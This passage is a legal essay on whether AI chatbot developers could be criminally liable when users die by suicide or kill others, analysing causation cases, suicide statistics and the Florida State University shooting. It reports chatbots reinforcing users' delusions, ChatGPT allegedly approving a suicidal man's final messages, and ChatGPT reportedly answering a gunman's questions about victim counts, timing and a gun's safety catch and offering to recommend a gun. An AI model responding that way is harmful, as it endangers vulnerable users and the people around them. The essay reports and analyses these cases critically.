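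An operator with no protocol would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. But breaking SB 243 is not itself homicide, and it would probably not count as the minor crime that one form of Californian involuntary manslaughter requires, because people enforce the law through civil claims. An operator could also comply with SB 243 and still be careless, for example by publishing a good protocol and then ignoring evidence that it had stopped working. In a British trial, a jury could consider SB 243 only as one of the other relevant matters under section 8, because it is not British safety legislation.

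### The developer's best answers

Clinicians disagree about how a chatbot should reply to someone in distress. When experts rated replies for OpenAI, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If a jury hears two respected psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply was appropriate, it should be slow to call the reply evidence of gross negligence. A defence based on such disagreement is much weaker where experts agree, for example, that a chatbot should not encourage a suicidal person to hide their plans from their family.

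The developer could also argue that stricter safeguards would hurt other users. Krook, although mainly concerned with manipulation, accepts that therapy chatbots may have benefits and reduce the cost of care. Someone who cannot afford a therapist, or is too ashamed to tell a relative, may find it easier to write to a chatbot. If the chatbot ends the conversation whenever they mention suicide, they may feel rejected and have nobody else to talk to. A reasonable developer might therefore keep the conversation going while encouraging the user to contact someone who can help. That choice could be defensible even if one user died.

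False alarms are a problem because most users are not suicidal. Suppose a detector identified 90 per cent of the 1.35 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week, and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.2 million people and wrongly flag about 9 million. Spending five minutes reviewing each case would require more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. Calling the police about everyone flagged would be absurd, and could be dangerous for some.

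OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says it must accept some false positives to find enough of the people at risk. The numbers are a good defence to the charge that a company failed to send help to everyone its software flagged, but a poor defence to the charge that it failed to show a crisis number, which costs almost nothing and does little harm to someone who does not need it. A developer could also reserve human review for the most explicit or persistent warnings. The difficulty of sorting through 10 million doubtful cases would not explain a failure to review any of 200 such warnings about one user.

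## Proving causation when the user took their own life

A developer that ignored 200 explicit warnings about one user may have been grossly negligent, but it is not guilty of homicide unless its negligence caused the user's death. Courts usually ask first whether the death would have happened anyway (factual causation), and then whether the law should hold the defendant responsible for it, particularly if someone else acted last (legal causation). Both are difficult to establish when the user died by suicide, because nobody can know for certain what the user would have done without the chatbot, and the user made the final decision.

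### Whether the user would have died anyway

The usual test of factual causation is whether the victim would have died "but for" the defendant's conduct. In *R v White* (1910), a man put poison in his mother's drink, but she died of heart failure before it could harm her. He was guilty of attempted murder but not murder, because she would have died at the same moment if he had done nothing.

The defendant need not be the only cause of the death, or even the main one. In *R v Cheshire* (1991), a man shot someone who died two months later from a complication of hospital treatment. The Court of Appeal upheld his murder conviction and said that jurors need not choose between competing causes if the defendant's acts made a significant, meaning more than negligible, contribution. A user's depression or recent bereavement would therefore not rule out causation if the developer's chatbot also contributed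 significantly to the death.

American courts use similar language but can be stricter. California's standard criminal instruction requires proof that the death would not have happened without the defendant's act, although the act need only be a substantial factor among several. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* explains that the state's civil courts also look for a "substantial factor". In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court rejected a heroin dealer's longer sentence for a customer's death because experts could say only that heroin had contributed alongside other drugs. That decision concerned one federal statute, but a developer's lawyers would cite it against any expert who said only that a chatbot had "played a part".

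In a negligence case, the prosecutor has to compare what the company did with what a careful company would have done, and a careful company might still have offered a chatbot. In the rushed launch, the comparison is with a chatbot that kept offering crisis referrals in long conversations. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that managers would have fixed the fault if they had finished the tests. Suppose a working referral then had a 50 per cent chance of persuading this user to contact someone, and that contact had a 70 per cent chance of preventing the death. The chance that careful testing would have saved the user is then only about 32 per cent. Even if each step were 90 per cent likely, the overall chance would be about 73 per cent.

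Proving causation takes fewer steps when the chatbot encouraged the suicide, because the prosecutor can ask the jury to imagine the same evening without the chatbot's last messages. The transcript may show that the user was hesitating, or had written to a friend about plans for the weekend. Earlier suicide attempts would help the defence but would not disprove causation. Shortening someone's life counts as causing their death, so the prosecutor need only prove that, without the messages, the user would not have died when they did.

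John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology at Northeastern University, doubts that plaintiffs can easily show how a technology harmed a particular person, according to Northeastern Global News' *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (2026). Wihbey was discussing civil suits, and a prosecutor would face a higher standard of proof.

### Why a 90 per cent chance of survival was not enough

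*R v Broughton* (2020) shows how demanding the criminal standard can be when the charge rests on a failure to help. *Causing death by failing to seek medical help* (2021) recounts that Louella Fletcher-Michie became gravely ill at the Bestival music festival in September 2017 after taking drugs that Ceon Broughton had supplied. He was with her but did not get her medical help, and a jury convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter. The prosecution's expert had estimated that she would have had a 90 per cent chance of survival if treated at 9.10 that evening.

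The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, finding that the estimate left a "realistic possibility" that she would have died anyway (2 Hare Court, 2020). Hancox, in *Causation in Gross Negligence Manslaughter*, quotes the court's comparison with an operation that carries a 10 per cent risk of death. A surgeon could tell the patient that the chances of survival were very good, but neither could be sure the patient would survive.

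The prosecution also had to show that the elements of the offence coincided in time. Broughton had to be in breach of his duty when the risk of death was already serious and obvious, and help at that stage had to be capable of saving her. This requirement would be hard to meet in many chatbot cases. If the danger became obvious only in a message sent ten minutes before the user died, the prosecutor would have to prove that a response within those ten minutes would have saved the user. Help might have been much more effective three weeks earlier, but the risk of death might not have been obvious then.

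Rasiah (2024), in *Causation in homicide*, criticises the decision in *Broughton*. The Court of Appeal gave considerable weight to the expert's statement that he could not say "beyond reasonable doubt" that earlier treatment would have saved the woman who died. Rasiah points to professional guidance under which experts give their opinion and the court decides whether it meets the legal standard. In *R v Dawson* (1985), the Court of Appeal had approved a direction that jurors could be sure of something a doctor could not establish as a scientific certainty. In *R v Misra*, an expert said in cross-examination that he was not sure the patient would have survived with proper treatment, but then said he was as certain as one could be. The court held that causation was entirely a matter for the jury. Rasiah fears that *Broughton* will make it very difficult to prosecute anyone for failing to help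 a person in danger.

Rasiah is right that an expert should not decide whether the evidence meets the criminal standard. But a juror who accepts that one patient in ten would have died despite treatment has good reason not to be sure that treatment would have saved this patient, unless other evidence distinguishes her from the one who would have died. Psychiatrists can predict much less precisely whether a suicidal person would have responded to help, so few could honestly give even a 90 per cent estimate. *Broughton* is therefore a greater obstacle to a charge that a developer failed to intervene than to a charge that its chatbot persuaded a hesitant user to take their own life.

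### How strong the statistics would have to be

Prosecutors might try to fill the gap with studies of many users. The simplest measure is relative risk (RR), which is the rate of suicide among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. If exposure never prevents a suicide, the share of deaths among exposed people that would not have happened without it is:

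Share attributable to exposure = (RR − 1) / RR

Suppose two groups of 100,000 people are alike except that one group uses a particular chatbot. In a year, 20 people in the chatbot group die by suicide, compared with 10 in the other group, so the relative risk is 2. The chatbot group had 10 more deaths than would otherwise have occurred, so the attributable share is 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent.

| Relative risk | Deaths per 100,000 non-users | Deaths per 100,000 users | Extra deaths | Attributable share |
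|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 190 | 95% |

Some American civil courts have used this reasoning. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families who blamed a morning sickness drug for birth defects to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The estimate in *Broughton* corresponds to a relative risk of 10, if Fletcher-Michie would certainly have died without treatment. By the same arithmetic, a 95 per cent share requires a relative risk of 20.

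However, English judges tell jurors that they must be sure, and courts do not define that standard as 95 per cent or any other number. Nothing in *Broughton* suggests that an estimate of 91 or 96 per cent would have been enough. The calculation only shows how large an effect researchers would have to find before statistics alone could come close to proving what happened to one person.

Using a study that compares chatbot users with non-users to show what caused one user's death depends on several assumptions. The most doubtful is that the two groups are otherwise alike. If suicidal people are more likely than others to confide in a chatbot, its users will have a higher suicide rate even if it has no effect on them. The user who died must also resemble the users in the study, and must have used a similar version of the model in a similar way.

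The formula can also make the chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose 100 people would have died without the chatbot, and it saves 30 of them but leads 30 others to die. The total is still 100, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives an attributable share of zero, although the chatbot caused 30 of the deaths. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins pointed out in the late 1980s that the formula can also miss deaths that an exposure merely brought forward. The law treats hastening a death as causing it, so a prosecutor could fairly object if the defence treated the formula's result as an upper limit on the share of deaths the chatbot caused.

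Suicide is rare, so studies comparing suicide rates among users and non-users are very expensive. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, researchers would need to follow about 260,000 users and as many similar non-users for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a doubled risk. A large developer has enough users, but it usually does not know which of them have died.

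*R v Wilson* (2018) may give prosecutors a way around these numbers. An uninsured driver who had taken cannabis hit a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour in a 30 zone. According to Rasiah's account of the judgment, the risk of death was 31 per cent at the driver's speed and 7 per cent at the speed limit. The relative risk was therefore about 4.4 and the attributable share was 77 per cent, a lower share than in *Broughton*. The Court of Appeal still upheld the conviction, because it was enough that the driving had materially increased the risk of death.

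If that test applied to manslaughter, a prosecutor would only have to show that a chatbot had made suicide materially more likely. But the court in *Wilson* relied on the purpose of one road traffic offence, causing death while uninsured, and *Broughton* is the more direct authority on gross negligence. The *Wilson* test would also expose developers to conviction for deaths that probably would have happened anyway, since even a 20 per cent increase in risk could be material. Parliament could create such an offence, but judges should be reluctant to extend manslaughter that far.

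### What research shows about suicide and delusions

No published study appears to have measured how much chatbot use changes a person's risk of suicide. Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns other outcomes, and the evidence that chatbots can worsen delusions is stronger than the evidence that they cause suicides.

In 2025 the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the transcripts, the chatbot encouraged some of her beliefs. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which could have contributed. Under the English rule on multiple causes, these other factors would not rule out the chatbot as a cause, but an expert would struggle to say that she would have stayed well without it.

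In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues looked for similar cases in the psychiatric records of nearly 54,000 patients. They reported 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by worsening delusions. Clinicians had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the true number could be much higher. But a note that a patient talked to a chatbot while becoming ill does not show that the conversations made the illness worse. Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford University had more direct evidence in 2026, when they analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs show how users and chatbots can build on each other's false statements. However, because the researchers chose people who already reported harm, the study cannot show how often this happens or what would have happened to these people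 without the chatbots.

Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed nearly 21,000 American adults and reported in 2026 that daily users of generative AI had about 30 per cent higher odds of at least moderate depression. If this were a relative risk of 1.3, and entirely an effect of AI, then AI would account for about 23 per cent of such depression among daily users. But depressed people may also use AI more, and a survey taken at one time cannot rule this out. In a 2025 experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but the researchers had not randomly assigned how much people used it, so this comparison has the same weakness.

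Other results suggest that chatbots can help. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave adults with mental health problems access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and found that their symptoms of depression fell more than those of a group on a waiting list. Staff supervised the conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about general-purpose products. In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 30 said that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody could check those reports, but they make it harder to assume that every conversation that seems dangerous increased the user's risk of suicide.

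The simulations by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cannot fill this gap. The researchers chose the underlying cases on the basis that a chatbot had contributed to the harm, so the results cannot be evidence that chatbots contribute.

American lawyers distinguish general causation, meaning that something can cause a type of harm, from specific causation, meaning that it caused that harm to a particular person. A psychiatrist could reasonably tell a jury that a chatbot can reinforce delusions. Proving that it did so in a particular case would depend on the user's medical history and the order of events in the transcript. A prosecutor's evidence would be strongest if a user who had been well for years began to express a delusion only after the chatbot suggested it.

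### Why a free decision breaks the chain

Even if the prosecutor proves that the user would not have died without the chatbot, English law may still treat the user as the only cause of the death. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction, holding that a supplier is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies.

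Criminal law generally treats adults as capable of making their own decisions. The House of Lords quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who accepted that urging a person to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but thought that this does not cause the act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. A free, deliberate and informed decision starts a new chain of causation. A developer would argue that a competent user's suicide is an intervening act of this kind.

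*Kennedy* also recognises exceptions, including for young or vulnerable people, people not fully responsible for their actions, and decisions that result from duress, necessity, deception or mistake. The judgment does not define vulnerability or set an age at which someone stops being young. These exceptions would probably decide most English cases about chatbots and suicide.

The Supreme Court confirmed the basic rule in December 2026, in a case about deception. Benjamin Field admitted that he had pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and had secretly drugged him. Farquhar changed his will in Field's favour and died in 2015 after drinking whisky. A jury convicted Field of murder after being told that Farquhar's decision to drink need not count as informed if he did not know that Field intended the whisky to kill him. The Court of Appeal held in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* that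 this was incompatible with *Kennedy*. The Supreme Court agreed that a supplier's secret wish to kill does not by itself make the decision uninformed, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Field, who denies killing Farquhar, faces a retrial (Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*).

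After *Field*, a developer's hidden motive would probably not be enough to prove causation, though a family might argue that their relative would never have trusted a chatbot had they known it was designed to keep them talking. A false belief about the act itself is different. The judges discussed a weak swimmer who enters the water because someone has falsely promised to rescue them. The Court of Appeal also records that the trial judge had ruled, on a separate charge, that driving someone to suicide could be murder if the defendant deceived them about the nature of the act. If a chatbot convinced a user that they would not really die, the prosecutor could argue that the user never made an informed decision to end their life.

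### When suicide does not break the chain

In September 2015, Berlinah Wallace threw acid over her former partner, Mark van Dongen. The attack left him paralysed and in constant pain, and in January 2017 doctors in Belgium lawfully ended his life at his request. Wallace's trial judge ruled that van Dongen's and the doctors' free choices had broken the chain of causation. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Wallace, R v* (2018). Van Dongen would never have faced the decision without the attack, and he made it in response to suffering the attack was still causing. A jury could therefore find that his decision was not free in the sense *Kennedy* requires.

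To convict Berlinah Wallace of murder, jurors had to be sure that her acid attack was a significant and operating cause of her victim's death, and that he might foreseeably take his own life as a result (Albion Chambers' *Adam Vaitilingam QC secures conviction in groundbreaking case*). They acquitted her of murder (Guildhall Chambers' *Richard Smith QC secures the acquittal of Berlinah Wallace*, 2018) but convicted her of throwing the acid. The acquittal does not show what they thought about causation, because she also denied throwing the acid deliberately.

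*Wallace* helps a prosecutor because the Court of Appeal recognised that a person's decision to die can be deliberate without being free. But a developer could distinguish the case on several grounds. The court emphasised that no earlier suicidal tendency blurred the causal connection, whereas many users tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began before they opened the app. Wallace had also committed a violent crime with lasting physical effects. Some academics believe *Wallace* departed from *Kennedy*, and the Supreme Court's support for *Kennedy* makes it riskier to extend *Wallace* to harm done by words.

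*R v Rebelo* (2021) may be closer to a chatbot case because the defendant was running a business. Bernard Rebelo sold a toxic chemical online as a slimming aid, and a 21-year-old woman with an eating disorder died after taking it. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for gross negligence manslaughter. It held that the jury was entitled to decide whether her mental condition prevented her from making a free and informed choice, even though she knew something of the danger. She had not wanted to die, but the case shows that a customer's mental illness can defeat the defence that she chose the risk herself.

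### Suicide after domestic abuse

English prosecutors have more experience of suicide cases involving abusive partners. In *R v Dhaliwal* (2006), a woman died by suicide after years of abuse by her husband. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision to stop his manslaughter trial because the prosecution had relied on psychological harm short of a recognised psychiatric illness, which the law did not count as bodily harm. But the court suggested that unlawful violence against a vulnerable person could arguably be manslaughter if it was a material cause of their suicide.

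The reason for stopping the trial would not protect a developer from a charge based on negligence, because such a charge, unlike the one against Dhaliwal's husband, does not require an unlawful assault. The court's comment on causation is therefore more relevant to chatbots than its decision, although the comment was tentative and concerned violence.

In 2017 Nicholas Allen pleaded guilty to the manslaughter of his former partner, Justene Reece, who died by suicide after he had stalked her for months. He was sentenced to ten years, but because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether he had caused her death. In January 2025 a jury acquitted Ryan Wellings of manslaughter over the suicide of Kiena Dawes, although she had left a note blaming him. The same jury convicted him of assault and of controlling or coercive behaviour. Jurors do not give reasons, but they may have been sure that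 he abused her and not sure that the abuse caused her death.

Edwards writes in *Domestic abuse-induced suicide* that suicides after abuse now outnumber domestic homicides. According to the Supreme Court's *R v Field (Respondent)* (2026), the Court of Appeal in *Field* noted that more such cases had recently reached the Crown Court, and three domestic abuse organisations intervened in the appeal that followed. How this law evolves could matter to chatbot developers, because an abuser can isolate someone and undermine their confidence through words alone. But an abusive partner usually means to control the victim and can often punish disobedience. A chatbot cannot follow a user home or take away their money, so the prosecutor would need other evidence that the user had lost the ability to choose freely.

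### Encouragement in Carter and Campbell

The best-known American case about encouraging suicide is *Commonwealth v. Carter*. In July 2014, Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old with a history of depression and suicide attempts, died by suicide in Massachusetts. Michelle Carter, his 17-year-old girlfriend, had repeatedly urged him by text message to carry out his plan. On the night he died, he stopped partway through because he was frightened. She told him by phone to continue, then listened without calling for help.

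Carter first appealed before her trial, arguing that words alone could not be involuntary manslaughter. The state's highest court rejected that argument in 2016. It held that she did not need to be physically present, and that a grand jury could find that her pressure had overwhelmed the willpower of a vulnerable young man. There was also evidence that he would not have resumed the attempt without her instruction.

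The judge who tried the case in 2017 was more cautious about causation. He found that the earlier messages had not caused the death, because Roy had broken the chain of causation by stopping the attempt. He found Carter guilty because she then told Roy to continue and did nothing to save him. In 2019 the highest court upheld the conviction. Carter objected that the main evidence of the instruction was her later message to a friend, but the court held that the trial judge could rely on it together with the other evidence. The court again concluded that she had overpowered Roy's will, and distinguished her conduct from a compassionate discussion with someone who had already decided to die.

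In *People v. Campbell* (1983), a Michigan appeal court reached the opposite result on a murder charge. Steven Campbell had encouraged a man who had been drinking heavily to kill himself, given him the means, and left before he died. The court ordered the charge dismissed because homicide means killing another person, and Campbell had only hoped that the man would kill himself. In *People v. Kevorkian* (1994), the Michigan Supreme Court also held that supplying the means of suicide is not murder, but suggested that doing so recklessly or negligently might be involuntary manslaughter.

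*Campbell* is therefore a weaker defence for a developer than it first appears, because prosecutors would probably not charge murder. *Carter* is a better guide to involuntary manslaughter, but its facts were extreme, as Carter knew Roy well and pressed him to go ahead after he had changed his mind. A prosecutor who relied on the case would need to find a similar moment in a chatbot's transcript. Months of gloomy conversation would be much less persuasive, because the judge who convicted Carter did not think her months of earlier messages had caused the death.

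### A minor, an adult in psychosis and a competent adult

A young teenager is the clearest exception to *Kennedy*, because a 13-year-old who dies by suicide is not a fully informed and responsible adult. A 17-year-old is a harder case, but English courts can override the refusal of life-saving treatment by anyone under 18, which suggests that the law does not treat a teenager's decision to die as final. Even when the teenager's youth prevents their decision from breaking the chain of causation, a prosecutor would still have to prove that the chatbot was a cause of the death.

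An adult in psychosis may not understand what death means, or may act on a belief that has no connection with reality. A court should readily find that such a decision was not free and informed. But the same illness is also another possible explanation for the death. The more ill the user was before the first conversation, the harder it is for the prosecution to show that they would have lived without the chatbot, even though it is easier to show that they did not choose freely.

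A developer could not disprove causation simply by arguing that an ordinary user would have been unharmed. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a stabbed woman died after refusing a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and the Court of Appeal held that violent attackers must take their victims as they find them. The rule might not apply as strongly to a careless company, but a prosecutor could argue that, with so many users, it is foreseeable that some will have psychosis. The prosecution's case would be strongest if the user's illness had been stable and their delusions became much worse while the chatbot endorsed them.

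In England, *Kennedy* will usually defeat the prosecution if the user was a competent adult. Being very unhappy does not make someone incapable of choosing, and English law generally presumes that adults can make their own decisions, including unwise ones. A prosecutor could call a psychiatrist to say that severe depression had left the user unable to consider any alternative. Jurors might accept that about a particular person, but if courts assumed it about everyone who died by suicide, the rule in *Kennedy* would never apply to suicide. In Massachusetts, the prosecutor could instead try to prove that the chatbot overpowered the user's will, but would need evidence that it did much more than agree or sympathize.

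### Information, encouragement and failure to intervene

A chatbot that only gives dangerous information resembles the supplier in *Kennedy*. Research on restricting access to dangerous means suggests that people in a crisis do not always look for an alternative, which weakens any argument by the developer that the user would have found the same information with a search engine. If the chatbot was the user's only source and answered within minutes of the death, the information may well have been a factual cause, but a competent adult's decision to use it would probably still break the chain of causation. The prosecutor would have a much better case if the information was false and the user did not realise that the act would be fatal.

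Encouragement gives a prosecutor a better answer to *Kennedy*, because it may help explain why the user's decision was not free. Ayanian reports that the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died in 2025, allege that ChatGPT replied to his final messages with approval on the morning of his death and told him that he "did good". OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. Even if the allegation is true, a prosecutor would need to know whether the replies changed what he did. The same words could persuade someone who was hesitating, or come after a decision that nothing would have changed. Earlier messages that separated a user from friends and family could matter more than the last ones, if an expert could connect them to the user's state of mind.

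A failure to intervene is usually the hardest of these to prove as a cause. The prosecutor must identify a safeguard that the developer should have used and show that it would have saved this user's life. Many people ignore crisis numbers, and an alert may reach a relative who is asleep. The case would be stronger if the user had responded to similar help before. For example, if two earlier referrals had each led the user to call a friend and abandon a suicide plan, jurors might be sure that a third would have done the same.

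These kinds of conduct can occur in one conversation. A chatbot might provide information, praise the user for being brave, and then fail to offer a referral. The prosecutor does not have to rely on only one of them, and the jury could consider their combined effect if the prosecutor could attribute each to a grossly negligent decision by the company. A negligent homicide charge would still fail in a state that follows the Model Penal Code's rule on suicide.

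### When preventing suicide was the duty

A prosecutor's most ambitious argument is that a suicide cannot break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Otherwise the duty would be useless, because whenever a breach led to a suicide, the suicide would excuse the defendant.

The House of Lords accepted this reasoning in a civil case, *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999). Martin Lynch died by suicide in a police cell. The police knew he was a suicide risk and accepted that they had been careless, but argued that he was of sound mind and had chosen to die. The House of Lords held that his choice did not break the chain of causation, because the police had a duty to guard against exactly that choice. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), it also held an employer liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after an industrial accident.

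Criminal courts have good reasons not to apply *Reeves* automatically. Lord Hoffmann said that duties to protect people of sound mind from themselves are very rare, and that the police had this one because Lynch was in their custody. The House of Lords could also halve the damages to reflect Lynch's own responsibility, but a criminal court deciding whether a company is guilty cannot divide responsibility in this way. In *Kennedy*, the House of Lords refused to treat an earlier pollution decision, which based causation on the purpose of the law the defendant had broken, as a general rule of criminal law.

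But *Kennedy* also describes causation as "not a single, unvarying concept to be mechanically applied". The drug supplier in that case had no duty to stop an adult from taking heroin, so the House of Lords did not have to decide how causation works when a defendant has such a duty. The unsuccessful corporate manslaughter case against an NHS trust over a patient's suicide gives some support to the view that a defendant with that duty can legally cause a suicide. The judge let jurors consider the charge, so the patient's own act evidently did not rule out a conviction in law.

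The argument is therefore sound if the prosecutor can establish a duty to prevent suicide, but a court would probably recognise only the narrower duty to take reasonable care in designing and running the chatbot. The prosecutor would have a stronger case against a company that had promised to alert a user's sister and did not.

Even then, *Reeves* would resolve only legal causation. The police controlled the cell and could watch the man, so it was fairly easy to show that proper care would have saved him. A developer usually cannot reach the user in person. It can change what its chatbot writes or contact someone else, but under *Broughton*, the jury would still have to be sure that one of those steps would have saved the user.

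## When the user kills someone else

When a user kills another person, the developer cannot argue that the victim chose to die. But the user has usually committed murder, and the prosecutor has to explain why the developer is guilty too. The prosecutor can charge the developer with aiding and abetting, which means helping or encouraging another person's crime with the state of mind the law requires. The alternative is to charge it with causing the death through its own negligence. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has mostly talked about aiding and abetting, although negligence is probably the better charge.

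### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and, by most counts, wounded six others near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

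Orlando Weekly describes more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, beginning in March 2024. He asked it about homework, clothes and relationships almost every day, and told it several times that he was suicidal. On the morning of the shooting, he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and how many victims it usually took to attract media coverage. ChatGPT answered that three or more deaths were often enough. A minute later he asked, "what about 3 plus at fsu", and it replied that the national media would almost certainly cover such a shooting. He also asked when the student union was busiest. His last question, three minutes before the shooting began, was about a gun's safety catch, and ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions.

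Ikner did not say in any of these reported exchanges that he was planning an attack. Many of the questions would look ordinary on their own, so a prosecutor would have to rely on their order and timing. Anyone who read them in sequence that morning should have been alarmed.

### The criminal investigation and OpenAI's answer

Uthmeier announced an inquiry into OpenAI on 9 April 2026 and a criminal investigation on 21 April. Florida law can treat anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, who is as guilty as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, prosecutors would charge it as a principal in first-degree murder (FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He admitted that it was not a person and that he did not yet know whether the company was criminally liable.

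The state's subpoenas demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also demanded organisation charts for three dates, a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the shooting. The Florida Attorney General's Office lists these demands in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. The list does not include safety test results or internal warnings, which would be the most useful evidence of recklessness or negligence, but investigators could have asked for those later.

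Uthmeier described the inquiry more broadly than the principal theory would suggest. He said investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). Whether someone should have acted differently matters a great deal to a negligence charge but very little to a charge of helping with a murder.

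OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found in public sources and did not encourage illegal or harmful activity. It also says that, after learning of the shooting, it identified an account it believed was Ikner's and gave the information to the police. The point about public sources is fair for most of the reported answers, but it is less convincing for one in which, according to Orlando Weekly, ChatGPT asked what Ikner planned to use some ammunition for and offered to recommend a suitable gun.

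OpenAI has asked a federal judge to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting. OpenAI argues that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

The state later added a second case to the criminal investigation. A man accused of killing two doctoral students at the University of South Florida in April 2026 had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot. Kveglis (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* that Uthmeier asked a judge on 28 September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it added safety measures. He made the request in the state's civil suit, so it does not depend on proving a crime.

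By early December 2026, Florida had announced no charges against OpenAI or its staff. Ikner's trial, which was due to start in October, will now begin on 8 June 2027 (WTXL's *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (2026)). Prosecutors can charge an accomplice before a verdict, but they would have to prove the murder as part of the case against OpenAI.

### Why aiding and abetting is a poor fit

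Under Florida's standard jury instruction, a person is a principal to someone else's crime only if they consciously intended it to happen and did or said something to help or encourage it. Uthmeier's comparison with a person leaves out intent, which is the hardest part of the case. A librarian who answered Ikner's questions would be guilty of murder if they understood his plan and wanted it to succeed, but not if they didn't realise what he was planning. The law does not recognise intention in a chatbot, and nobody has reported that an OpenAI employee read Ikner's messages before the shooting or wanted him to kill anyone.

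Proof that OpenAI knew some of its users were planning crimes and served them anyway would usually not be enough to convict it. *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeal case, shows why. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes who used it to take calls from clients. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. The court held that he had to intend to further the prostitution, and that his knowledge alone did not prove this intent. He had not charged those customers more or given them any special help. Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, expects a developer to have much the same defence, because it builds a chatbot for legal purposes and gains nothing from a murder.

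But the court in *Lauria* also suggested that knowledge might be enough for a serious felony, giving the example of an answering service that knowingly carried ransom calls for kidnappers. Murder is more serious than kidnapping, so a prosecutor in California could cite this passage against a developer whose staff knew that a particular user was planning to kill and kept serving that user. The passage would not help in the Florida State University case without evidence that someone at OpenAI knew about Ikner.

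### What separated Backpage from FedEx

Two federal prosecutions of businesses with criminal customers had very different results. Backpage was a classified advertising website that the Department of Justice called the internet's leading forum for prostitution advertisements. In 2018, prosecutors charged seven people involved in running it with promoting prostitution, among other offences. Just Security describes evidence that staff removed explicit language from advertisements before publishing them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Two executives pleaded guilty. A jury convicted two more of conspiring to promote prostitution and a co-founder, Michael Lacey, of money laundering. It acquitted two other defendants despite the evidence of editing and coaching.

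In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with conspiring to distribute drugs because it delivered parcels for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that officials had warned the company several times, and that it kept delivering even after some pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. Four days into the trial, prosecutors dropped the case without explanation. The judge had asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who were in regular contact with FedEx but had never told it to stop delivering for online pharmacies.

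FedEx allegedly knew a great deal, so knowledge does not explain the difference. Backpage's staff gave customers help that was useful only for breaking the law, whereas FedEx treated the pharmacies like its other customers. Just Security also points out that Backpage built its business around prostitution, while the pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's. However, the FedEx case sets no precedent because it was withdrawn, and FedEx's competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations.

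The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted the attack by letting the group use their platforms. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the same services to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. Evidence too weak to make a company pay damages should probably not be enough to convict it of murder.

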